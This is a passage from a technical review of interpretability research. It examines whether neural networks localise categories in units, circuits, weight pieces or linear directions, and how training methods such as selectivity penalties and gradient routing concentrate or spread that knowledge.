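If we ablate the second and third parts together, the total is still 2, so the first part looks sufficient and the other two irrelevant. But if we ablate only the second, the total is −3 and the answer is wrong. If we ablate only the third, the total rises to 7. The answer therefore depends on the second and third parts cancelling each other, although the circuit leaves both out. A large network has an enormous number of such combinations, and a search that favours small circuits will tend to find them.

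Cancellation can also make a circuit better at a task than the full network. If the third part contributes −8 instead of −5, the total is −1 and the full network is wrong, but the first part alone still contributes 2, which gives the right answer. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found this kind of mismatch in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They compared the full model with four circuits, one found by hand and three by automatic search. Under mean ablation, the circuits gave the same answer as the model in 97.3–99.5% of the cases the model got right, but in only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. In most of the cases the model got wrong, the circuits gave the right name.

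Models often make errors by a narrow margin, so a small disturbance can reverse them. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had equally narrow margins, the difference shrank on several other tasks but remained on this one. They then added attention heads at particular positions back to the circuit found by hand. With 63 additions, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had left out influences that helped determine the model's answers. This was hard to see in average performance because the model was wrong on fewer than 1% of the test sentences.

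*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a smaller effect of the same kind after extra training that concentrates a task in fewer components. On a test of agreement, the circuits had a median accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 76.4% for the original models. The paper attributes this to the ablation removing distracting pathways, but the extra training may also have contributed.

### Requiring every larger set to work

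A stricter test would catch the cancellation in the example. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, require a set of important parts to work both by itself and in combination with any of the other parts:

output with T ≈ output with N, for every set T that contains S

As before, N is the whole network and S is the set being tested. In the example, the first part fails because adding the third part changes the total from 2 to −3. If the total has to stay close to 2, only the complete set of three passes. However, the test does not rule out redundancy. In the copy network, any single unit passes because adding more copies never changes the answer.

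Even with 20 parts outside S, there are more than a million sets to check. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combination of ablations. If the combination it finds leaves the output almost unchanged, the others should be harmless too, unless the search missed a more damaging one.

They apply the test to pieces of the weights instead of to units. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices of rank one, like the changes that ROME makes. A separate network estimates how important each piece is at each position in a text, on a scale from g = 0 to g = 1. The adversary may then replace the original matrix W with

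W′ = m₁W₁ + m₂W₂ + … + mₙWₙ, where each m lies between that piece's g and 1

A piece with g = 1 must stay at full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. The adversary adjusts the values of m to push the output as far as possible from that of the original model. Training changes the pieces and the importance estimates to keep this difference small while marking as few pieces as possible as important. Training also uses random values of m and penalises pieces that are important too often, which makes it less likely that one piece will combine unrelated jobs.

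Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It produced nearly 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at any position in a text. When they ran the method with between half and four times as many pieces available, the number it used hardly changed. This suggests that the division reflects something about the model and not just the number of pieces available. But a model reduced to its important pieces predicted text only about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training.

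In one of their examples, the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". A search without an adversary found six pieces that together raised this to 0.895. The six formed two plausible pathways, one that carried the information that a princess is female and another that used the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. When an adversary could choose which of the other pieces to bring back, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that used random combinations instead of an adversary found a circuit of 14 pieces that failed just as badly.

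A search that included the adversary kept 150 pieces. With only those pieces running, the probability of "her" was close to 1, and the adversary could reduce it only to 0.443. The six-piece circuit included the strongest pathways to "her" but left out the pieces that suppress other predictions. For the sentence "The prince lost his crown", the corresponding search kept 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the first sentence at the same positions, so these larger sets are not specific to one gender.

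Even the full decomposition does not completely pass the strict test. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the adversary could move the model's predictions, on a scale where 0 means no change, and got 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. They do not think a decomposition should have to withstand an unlimited search, because a strong enough adversary can add up tiny stray effects from parts that normally do nothing. But they have no principled rule for when to stop the search, so the number of parts that count as responsible for a prediction depends on how long it runs.

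The pieces also do not correspond to the units or attention heads that earlier searches used. In the attention layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined most closely, every piece of the query and key weights extended over several heads. One pair of pieces made the model attend to the most recent words. Removing the interaction between these two pieces greatly weakened this attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong, so a single mechanism in the weights operated in several heads at once.

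## Evidence from directions that run across many units

Bushnaq and colleagues found a mechanism that operated across several attention heads, so it had a definite location but did not match any one part of the wiring diagram. A category could be localised in the same way. It may shift the activation of every unit in a layer and still depend on a single quantity, a fixed weighted sum of those activations. Researchers call such a sum a direction because its weights point one way in a space with an axis for each unit.

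### One signal in a hundred units

Take a layer of 100 units and a set of pictures, half of which show cats. A cat raises each unit's activation by 0.5 on average. Each activation also varies from picture to picture with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. If we add up m of the units, the shift grows m times but the noise only √m times. Answering "cat" whenever the total is above its halfway point is then right with probability

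accuracy = Φ(0.25 × √m)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. One unit gives 60%, a random 50 give 96%, and all 100 give 99%. Removing one unit from the hundred costs about 0.02 percentage points. Like the voting network, this layer has no small set of units that the category needs.

The category does depend on one direction. Let h be the list of activations and v a list of 100 weights of 0.1 each, which has length 1. The weighted sum v·h is 5 higher for cats, with a noise of only 1. To erase this direction, we subtract the average of all 100 activations from each unit. Every unit stays in place and keeps 99% of its random variation, but the remaining activations contain no information about whether the input is a cat, so even the best possible probe would be right only half the time.

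We could also describe the layer with rotated axes, so that the first points along v and the other 99 lie at right angles to it. The first coordinate then carries the whole shift of 5 and the others carry none. The rotation preserves the distances between patterns and loses no information. Whether the category is spread across 100 coordinates or confined to one therefore depends on the choice of axes.

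Individual units are arguably the natural axes, because a network applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this view with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that information lies in subspaces (sets of one or more directions) and that a single unit is only a special case.

### More features than units

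The layer's 100 units allow at most 100 directions at right angles to one another. One category uses one of these and leaves 99 free, but a network that has to represent thousands of features must let their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it by fitting three colours into two dimensions. Red points along (1, 0), green along (−½, √3/2) and blue along (−½, −√3/2), so the three directions are as far apart as possible. The layer adds up the directions of whichever colours are present. To read a colour back, we multiply the total by that colour's direction and turn negative results into zero:

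| Colours present | Raw readings for red, green, blue | Final readings |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works for one or two colours, but it cannot distinguish all three from none. Superposition therefore relies on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

Anthropic showed in 2022 that training can produce such an arrangement. Its toy model squeezed n features into a smaller number of units, d, and tried to recover them:

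x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the features, Wx gives the resulting activations, and Wᵀ measures the activations along each feature's direction. The bias b acts as a threshold, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When features were rarely active, gradient descent sometimes found directions spread almost evenly, like the three colours, with a slightly negative bias that suppressed the small overlaps between them.

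Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved conditions under which this kind of readout works. They simplified the problem by treating each feature as either on or off and requiring only that the readout be positive for exactly the features that are on. If the active features are chosen at random, the readout almost always succeeds with up to roughly d/log n of them. If it must succeed for every possible combination of active features, the limit is only about √d.

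Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with 50 features represented as directions across 25 units, where any two directions have a cosine of 1/7 or −1/7. (The cosine is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.) Each active feature therefore adds or subtracts 1/7 from the reading of every other. With three features active, the reading is at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7 for an active feature and at most 3/7 for an inactive one, so a threshold between the two always works. With four active, both limits are 4/7, so no threshold is guaranteed to work. The readout can still recover some larger combinations, including one of six features in their example, because the positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

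In such a layer, switching off a unit can disturb many features at once. Erasing one feature's direction disturbs the others much less. With a cosine of 1/7 between directions, it removes 1/49, or about 2%, of the squared length of every other feature. A direction can therefore be selective in a layer where no set of units is. The separation is imperfect, however. Englberger and Dhami (2025) point out in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* that three concepts in a two-dimensional space cannot all have directions at right angles, so an experimenter cannot set all three independently. In the colour example, erasing red also removes a quarter of the squared length of green and of blue.

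These theorems show that a network could store and read features this way, but not that any actual language model does. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover the overlapping directions from real models, but Arora and colleagues found that, for subject-verb agreement, circuits built from autoencoder features were no smaller than circuits built from units.

### How to test a direction

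Researchers use four main experiments on a direction v of length 1:

- Probe: calculate v·h and check whether it predicts the category.
- Erase: replace h with h − (v·h)v, or set v·h to its average, and check whether the network loses the category.
- Add: replace h with h + cv, for some number c, and check whether the network answers "cat" when there is no cat.
- Swap: run the network on a second input, the source, and copy its value of v·h into the run on the first input, the base.

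In the layer of 100 units, adding 5v to the activations for a car raises every unit by 0.5, exactly the change a cat would make. A swap usually disturbs the network less than an addition of arbitrary size, because it sets v·h to a value that the network produces on a real input. But that value may never occur in normal use alongside the rest of the base input's activations.

All four experiments assume that the category has the same direction wherever it occurs. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, treat this as a matter of degree. They take the direction from circles to squares among red shapes, take it again among blue shapes, and measure the cosine α between the two. A probe trained only on red shapes then makes errors on blue ones at a rate of roughly

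error = Φ(−α × s/2σ)

where s is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, and σ is the noise along the probe's direction. With a distance of 5 and a noise of 1, as in the layer of 100 units, the error is 0.6% if the directions coincide, 11% if α is 0.5, and 50% if they are at right angles. In an image network that Yang and colleagues trained, α rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. They also proved, for simplified networks, that the nonlinear function in each unit weakens the alignment, and found signs of the same effect in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. A network may therefore have somewhat different directions for cats in photographs and cats in drawings.

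Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2023, uses swaps to find a direction as well as to test it. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm. For the task with two pairs of items, it might be the procedure that calculates B₁ from the shapes and B₂ from the faces, then compares them. To find B₂:

1. Choose a base input in which both pairs match, so the right answer is "yes", and a source input in which the faces differ.
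2. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give B₂ the value it has for the source. B₁ is now 1 and B₂ is 0, so the algorithm answers "no".
3. Make the corresponding swap in the network, along a candidate direction or a small set of directions.
4. Adjust the candidate by gradient descent, leaving the network's weights alone, until the network's answers after many such swaps agree with the algorithm's.

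The final score is the percentage of swaps for which the algorithm and the network agree. If every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with the same result, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. In the trained network that Geiger and colleagues discuss, rotating the axes of a hidden layer was enough to reveal B₂.

### Sudoku with directions and single units

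A small model that solves Sudoku seems to use both directions and dedicated units. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on worked solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. The model reads the clues as a list of placements, such as a 5 in row 1 and column 1, then continues the list. It completed 97.5% of new grids correctly.

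Kniazev and Fijalkow trained linear probes on the 576 numbers that each layer passes to the next, at the point where the clues end. Probes for the digit in each cell were right only about 80% of the time. Probes for whether a digit was already present in a row, column or three-by-three box were perfect in the middle layers. Probes for whether a digit was still possible in a cell were perfect there too, but their directions overlapped. The cosine between the directions for two cells was about 0.33 if the cells shared only a row, a column or a box, and about 0.65 if they shared a box and also a row or column. These values are close to the 1/3 and 2/3 we would expect if each cell's direction were the sum of three equal signals at right angles, one each for its row, column and box.

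The model therefore seems to keep track of 243 facts about rows, columns and boxes and to derive the 729 facts about cells from them. Only the smaller set would fit into 576 numbers without any overlap.

To test whether the model uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 positions in which it was about to place a digit. They replaced the row, column and box signals with those from one step later, when the digit was already on the board. At layer 4, the score for that placement fell from 16.8 to −7.9, and the model's first choice changed in more than 99% of cases. The new first choice was a legal move 73% of the time, so the swap had not simply broken the model.

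The same swap also changed the first choice in at least 95% of cases in the three earliest layers tested, where Kniazev and Fijalkow think the representation has not yet formed. A changed first choice is therefore weak evidence by itself. The drop in score is more informative, because it was about 25 at layer 4 but 9 to 15 in those early layers.

Some of the components that handle these signals are local. One attention head in the middle of the network specialises in columns 4 to 6. Replacing its output with its average raised the scores of illegal placements in those columns by 1.4 and slightly lowered them in other columns.

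The last step is even more localised. Kniazev and Fijalkow studied cells in which only one digit remains possible. In 98.77% of more than a million such cases, the right digit already ranked first among the nine for its cell before the last feed-forward layer. That layer has 3,456 units, 91 of which each respond to a particular cell when only one digit is left for it. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such unit and ten have two. An active unit raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by almost the same amount. It therefore indicates that the cell is ready to fill, while the middle layers determine which digit goes there.

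Kniazev and Fijalkow took 1,000 positions with two such cells, found the unit or units for the cell that the model was about to fill, and set them to their average activation. The score of the right placement fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the score for the other cell rose slightly. The model therefore depends on these few units to fill the first cell, but not the other. They come close to being a responsible subset for "this cell is ready", though they could not choose a digit alone. Sudoku may favour such tidy units more than photographs of cats would, because it has exact rules and a fixed list of cells.

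### Swaps along unused pathways

A layer has infinitely many directions, so a search over directions has much more freedom than a search over units and may find one that the network never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network of three hidden units that copies its input x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

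The first unit, h₁, varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, could change the output but is always 0. Only the third, h₃, normally carries the input to the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, and we swap along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 for the base and 5 for the source, so the swap adds 2 to each and turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ would have given the same output, but here h₃ has not changed. Instead, the variation in h₁ has activated h₂, which is normally dormant.

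Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in the task with Mary and John. Alignment search produced a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to carry the order of the two names. Swapping activations along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but swapping the whole layer's activations increased that preference by 8%. After they removed the part of the direction that the layer's outgoing weights ignore, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. Such layers have many directions that the outgoing weights ignore. This one has 3,072 units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the output.

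Makelov and colleagues also showed that a rank-one edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, which may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that did not seem to hold them. Makelov and colleagues still accept some swaps along directions. They found another direction for the order of the names, in the running total that the model's layers add to, and it kept most of its effect when they removed the ignored part.

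Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, denied that these effects are illusions, calling such an effect "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". They argued that even h₃ would fail the test, because part of its direction lies among the combinations that don't affect the output. They calculated that swapping along the remaining part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

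That calculation uses the remaining part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the definition of a swap requires, the output is 5. The remaining part of the suspect direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so the test cannot distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this tiny network. This supports Wu and colleagues' general point, though not their numbers. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this example, because a rotation of the hidden layer would give the suspect direction the role of h₃. They hold that no such rotation within a single layer is available in GPT-2.

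Wu and colleagues also objected that the direction in GPT-2 has little effect, since swapping it changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. They usually see much higher rates, such as about 85% in an earlier study of a reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter even if it rarely changes the answer by itself, because three components with effects of this size would together change it reliably.

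To find where a network keeps a category, the most important comparison is with swapping the whole layer. That swap copies everything in the layer, including the suspect direction, yet it did not reduce the preference for the right name. Either the layer does not normally supply this information, or another part of the layer always cancels the direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues consider the second explanation implausible.

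### Parts with larger effects than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turned this comparison into a general check. Let Δ be the difference between the source's activations and the base's, and let w list how strongly the answer depends on each activation. For small changes,

effect of a swap along v = (w·v)(v·Δ)

effect of swapping everything = w·Δ

The effects of swapping along directions at right angles then add up to the effect of swapping all the activations. Suppose the two inputs differ only in the first of two activations, so Δ = (1, 0), and the answer depends equally on both, so w = (1, 1). Swapping both activations has an effect of 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and swapping along the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.21. Swapping along one direction can therefore have a larger effect than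 swapping all the activations, but only if the remaining directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign. Any search that rewards larger effects will favour such directions.

Alignment search usually rewards larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz ran it at 18,221 sites in six small language models, where a site is a position in the sentence at one layer. At 16,489 of them, swapping the direction it found had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole state. In one example, a model judged whether a film review ending "I cherished it" was positive. Swapping the whole state at the verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input, while swapping one learned direction there had 86%.

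Most of the excess came from the training objective. At the last state before the output, directions trained in the usual way had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the whole input, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz started from the same directions but trained them to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead of exceeding it, the median result was within 3% of that effect. Testing on new examples did not remove the excess, which remained in 223 of the 224 cases where it was possible in one set of tasks.

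They recommend measuring the effect of the whole state at every site where someone reports a learned direction, both alone and together with another part of the sentence. If the direction has a larger effect than the whole state, the excess should not count as stronger evidence. If the whole state has no effect, the direction is not evidence that the network uses that site. They found 4,300 sites where a direction had an effect but the whole state had no significant one, although most of those effects were small. The Sudoku directions are less exposed to this problem because they came from probes rather than a search for large effects. The check measures only the size of an effect, so it cannot show that a direction stands for the category in question.

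### Translations that do the work themselves

A rotation is a limited way to redescribe a layer, whereas the theorem of Sutter and colleagues allows any reversible translation, however complicated. If a layer gives every input its own pattern of activation, an unrestricted translation can work like a lookup table. For each pattern, the table lists whether the faces match, and for each swap, it lists which pattern will make the later layers give the required answer. The table then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every answer.

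Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible translations on networks that could not do the tasks. In language models with random weights, the translation gave the right result for 100% of swaps in the task with Mary and John. Small random networks scored over 80% in the task with two pairs of items. The researchers could also align the algorithm with the smallest trained language models they tested, which could not complete the sentences with the right name. As with an overly flexible probe, these scores measured what the translation had learned. As training progressed, though, a simpler translation was enough for a perfect match.

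Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear translations, they will miss anything encoded in another way, as in the parity network. Geiger and colleagues discuss a small recurrent network, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that stores each symbol's identity in a direction and its position in the size of the activation along that direction. But researchers can find any variable they like if they allow every translation. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to trade for accuracy.

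### Restrictions that make a location meaningful

The best argument for linear translations is that they do little computation of their own. Each unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of activations, so it can measure activity along a direction in one step. Computing a parity takes further steps, and if the translation performs them, the result is little evidence of what the network does. Geiger and colleagues knew of no one who had found a non-linearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though some features need more than one direction. Linearity therefore seems a reasonable default for these models, but it could be wrong for a particular category.

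Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that even linear alignment search finds effects in untrained models, so linearity is not enough by itself. One control is to repeat the search with arbitrary labels and subtract the resulting score, which measures how well the search can do when there is no category to find. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of methods for locating concepts, reports scores with this correction for nine sizes of language model. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared those published scores and found that alignment search was no more selective on the typical task than copying the whole state in seven of the nine sizes.

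The number of directions also matters, because a subspace with 90 of a layer's 100 dimensions no more counts as a location than 90 of its units would. A direction should also work on a kind of input that wasn't used to find it, such as drawings if it was found using photographs.

Selectivity is as important for directions as for units. Suppose that dogs, like cats, raise every unit in the layer of 100 by 0.5. The direction v would still separate cats from cars with 99% accuracy, and erasing it would still make cats impossible to recognise. But v would be a direction for pets, not specifically for cats, and only a test that included dogs would show this.

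## Evidence from training networks to localise or spread a category

In all the experiments on image classifiers described so far, researchers searched a trained network for a category. They can also intervene during training to make the network concentrate a category in a few units or spread it over many, and then check whether it still learns the category. Ablation cannot test this, because removing a cat unit only shows how much a network depends on a unit it learned to use. Another network might have learned cats equally well without forming such a unit.

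### Penalising selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

The class selectivity index is averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. The average leaves out the output layer, whose units have to be selective. Because training lowers the loss, a positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training.

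The experiments used three image classifiers. ResNet18 was trained on photographs in 200 classes, while ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 were trained on photographs in ten classes, including cats and dogs. Each setting was repeated with 20 different sets of starting weights.

| Network | Average selectivity | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, α = 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| ResNet18, α = −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
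| ResNet18, α = −3 | 0.12 | No significant difference from α = 0 |
| ResNet20 | 2.5 times lower than normal | Unchanged |
| ResNet20 | About 20 times lower than normal | About 2 points lower |
| VGG16 | 5 times lower than normal | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16 | 10 times lower than normal | About 1 point lower |

ResNet18 became less accurate than normal only when its average selectivity fell below about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity did more harm, lowering accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5. Most units were still active for at least 80% of inputs when accuracy had already dropped, which is evidence against the explanation that the reward had silenced most units on most pictures.

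A network can therefore learn to recognise cats with hardly any units that respond mainly to cats. This does not quite rule out a small subset of units being responsible for recognising them. The index compares average activations, so it misses units like those in the parity network. The normal average in ResNet20 was 0.22, and a twentieth of that is 0.011. That would allow about one unit in a hundred to be fully selective, although the penalty applies to those units too.

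The penalty might also have moved the category from single units to a direction across many units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation of its axes that gave the highest selectivity. Even this maximum fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The exception makes sense because the output unit for cats takes a weighted sum of the activations just before it, so the network needs a usable direction for the category there, however little any single unit favours it.

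Selective units may still matter while a network is learning. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a larger classifier, ResNet-50, as it learned a thousand classes. Selectivity in its early and middle layers rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then fell over the next few passes. Removing the most selective units did more damage at that stage than later, though removing random units did even more. Penalising selectivity from the start significantly reduced the network's final accuracy, while starting the penalty after five passes hardly changed it.

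Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the early selective units provide crude shortcuts while the network still behaves almost like a single weighted sum, but they do not know how these shortcuts help later learning. Their result is hard to reconcile with the finding that ResNet18 became more accurate under a penalty that applied throughout training. The two experiments used different networks and sets of photographs, and either difference might explain the discrepancy.

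### Local codes that appear without a reward

Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues at the University of Bristol asked when a network develops units devoted to one category without being rewarded for it in training. Their criterion was much stricter than the selectivity index. A hidden unit counts as a local code for cats only if every cat activates it more than any non-cat does, or if every cat activates it less than any non-cat does.

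Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial data. Each input was a string of 500 zeros and ones. Inputs of the same class shared a block of 50 ones, and the rest of the string was random. All the networks sorted the inputs into the ten classes perfectly, and usually between 0% and 10% of their hidden units were local codes.

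The number of local codes depended on how much the members of a class had in common. It fell as the researchers randomly erased more of the shared block, reaching zero when about 40% of the block was missing. Local codes were also fairly common when the network's output was a pattern across 50 units, but very few formed when each class had its own output unit. Since ordinary image classifiers have one output unit per class, Gale and colleagues expect few local codes in the layer just before the output. Ranadive and colleagues found that selectivity stayed high in the last part of ResNet-50, but a unit can score high on the selectivity index and still fail the stricter test.

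Dropout raised the number of local codes, but only at high rates. The average was 18 per network without dropout, 16 when training switched off 20% of the hidden units at a time, 21 at 50%, 35 at 70% and 74 at 90%. To explain this, Gale and colleagues argue that if dropout removes a fifth of the units, a fully distributed code loses a fifth of its information every time, while a single local unit survives intact four times out of five. Duplicates make a local code more likely to survive. With 74 local codes for ten classes, each class has about seven on average, and at 90% dropout at least one of seven survives 52% of the time, compared with 10% for a single unit.

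The argument is less persuasive at ordinary dropout rates, because a distributed code can lose a fifth of its information without making many more mistakes. If 20 of the 101 units in the voting network drop out, its accuracy falls only from 98% to about 97%. This may be why the number of local codes barely changed until dropout exceeded 50%. At high rates, dropout seems to have made these networks more like the copy network, in which each unit is selective but none is necessary.

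Another theory was that local codes help when similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as when people with similar faces have different names. Vankov and Bowers (2017) tested this in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?* by pairing random inputs with random outputs. They varied the number of pairs, the density of the inputs and the size of the hidden layer, and found no local codes in any of 36 conditions. They also found none when ten different inputs shared each output.

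Vankov and Bowers then trained networks on 400 photographs of 40 people. When each photograph had its own output, no local codes formed. When all ten photographs of a person shared one output, an average of six units per network each responded to one particular person. Vankov and Bowers could not explain why this happened with faces and not with random patterns. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from Bristol, found that selectivity rises when a class is more systematic, meaning that similar inputs lead to the same output. This agrees with the effect of the shared block, and it could help explain the result with faces, since photographs of one person are alike. But Vankov and Bowers had also tried random patterns with very similar members in each category and found no local codes, so similarity cannot be the whole explanation.

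### Holding several words at once

The Bristol group found more local codes in networks that had to remember several things at the same time. Suppose a network represents four letters with pairs of units: A activates units 1 and 2, B activates 3 and 4, C activates 1 and 3, and D activates 2 and 4. Each letter has a distinct pattern, but A and B together activate all four units, and so do C and D, so both pairs produce the same pattern. Theorists call this ambiguity the superposition catastrophe. It does not arise if each letter has its own unit. The University of Bristol gives the example of people's names, where separate units for Monica and Joey can be active together without confusion.

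*Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* proposes in its title a reason for selective codes. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) then examined whether networks with such codes could also handle new words. Connections among their model's 200 hidden units let it keep earlier words active while it read later ones. Each word combined one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten closing consonants, giving 1,000 possible words. They trained the model on either 30 or 300 of these, presented singly or in lists of up to nine that it had to repeat in order.

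Local codes for letters appeared only when the model learned lists from the larger vocabulary. In that condition, 33 of the 200 hidden units were selective for a letter, together covering 23 of the 30 letters, and the model repeated lists of new words very well. After training on lists from the small vocabulary, it could repeat familiar words but failed badly on new ones.

Bowers and colleagues think the model coped with the small vocabulary by guessing whichever familiar words best fitted an ambiguous blend, but that with 300 words too many combinations fitted, so only separate codes for letters would work. When the words came one at a time, the model used distributed codes and still got 81% of new words right after training on the small vocabulary and 100% after the large one, so the experiment does not show that learning in general needs local codes.

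Bowers and colleagues also removed the selective units one at a time. This almost never affected words without the unit's preferred letter. Removing a unit that switched on for a letter caused errors on 25% of the words containing that letter, but the effect varied widely between units. The model failed on every word with an "i" when it lost an "i" unit with a selectivity of 0.42, but losing another "i" unit with a selectivity of 0.99 made no difference. As in Morcos's ablations of image classifiers, the more selective unit was not the more important one.

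The explanation based on blended patterns is in doubt. Martin increased the potential for ambiguous blends in networks of this kind and did not find more highly selective units. In the same thesis, Martin also found that a unit is rarely most important for the class it is most selective for.

### Confining knowledge to chosen units

Researchers can also decide in advance which units will learn a category, instead of rewarding selectivity in general. Gradient descent normally lets every training example change all the weights. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiplied some of the gradients by zero, depending on the example, so that the example changed only a chosen part of the network.

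One demonstration used a network that compresses an image of a digit into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the image. During training, images of the digits 0 to 4 could change only how the network computed the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only how it computed the last 16. A second network, then trained to reconstruct images from only the last 16 numbers, could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9 but produced almost the same blur for every image of 0 to 4. This separation would not have happened without the restriction, because a compression learned from only one group of digits normally works well for the other group too.

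In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the learning for a single word, "California", to one of the channels that carry information between layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that channel also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed. They call this effect absorption and explain it in three steps:

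1. The labelled examples create units in the chosen region that are useful for a wider range of examples.
2. Those units also respond to related examples without labels, and reduce the network's errors on them.
3. Smaller errors lead to smaller corrections, so the rest of the network learns less about the same subject.

Results from a rival method support this explanation. The method sends each example through only one of two separate modules, so the units for the labelled examples cannot help with the unlabelled ones, and absorption did not occur.

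The separation was less clean in a larger model. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words about viruses and genetics to 80 units in each of eight layers, then deleted those units. This made the model worse at predicting text about biological hazards, and even worse at predicting ordinary text. After a little more training on ordinary text, the remaining damage was mostly confined to biology.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method under the name selective gradient masking. They set aside one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, along with 64 of its feed-forward units, out of 2,048 in one experiment and 4,096 in another. To confine Spanish to these parts in a model that was learning both English and Spanish, they used the following rule:

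| Training text | Parts that process it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as Spanish | All | Only those set aside |
| Labelled as English | All except those set aside | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The bilingual model had 64 million parameters and learned from children's stories. As the one exception to the rule, Spanish text could also change the numbers that represent words and word fragments at the input. After training, the researchers zeroed the set-aside weights.

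To imitate imperfect labelling, the researchers left some of the Spanish unlabelled. When a fifth of it was unlabelled, or 144 million tokens (words and word fragments), the model without its set-aside parts predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The remaining parts had therefore learned less than 1% of what the unlabelled text could have taught. This leakage was smaller in larger models, though the largest in that comparison was tiny by current standards.

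Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by giving the bilingual model new text without masking and measuring how much each example would change the weights. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish examples would change the set-aside parts much more than the other parts, while English examples would do the reverse. However, both languages would change the other parts by similar amounts, which is hard to reconcile with so little leakage. The researchers suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

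Their second experiment confined biology to set-aside units in a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. After the researchers removed those units, the model was worse at biology than models that had never seen the biology articles, compared at the same level of general performance. Articles on medicine and chemistry also contain some biology, and absorption would have drawn part of it into the set-aside units. The method slowed learning of everything else by about 6%, measured in computation.

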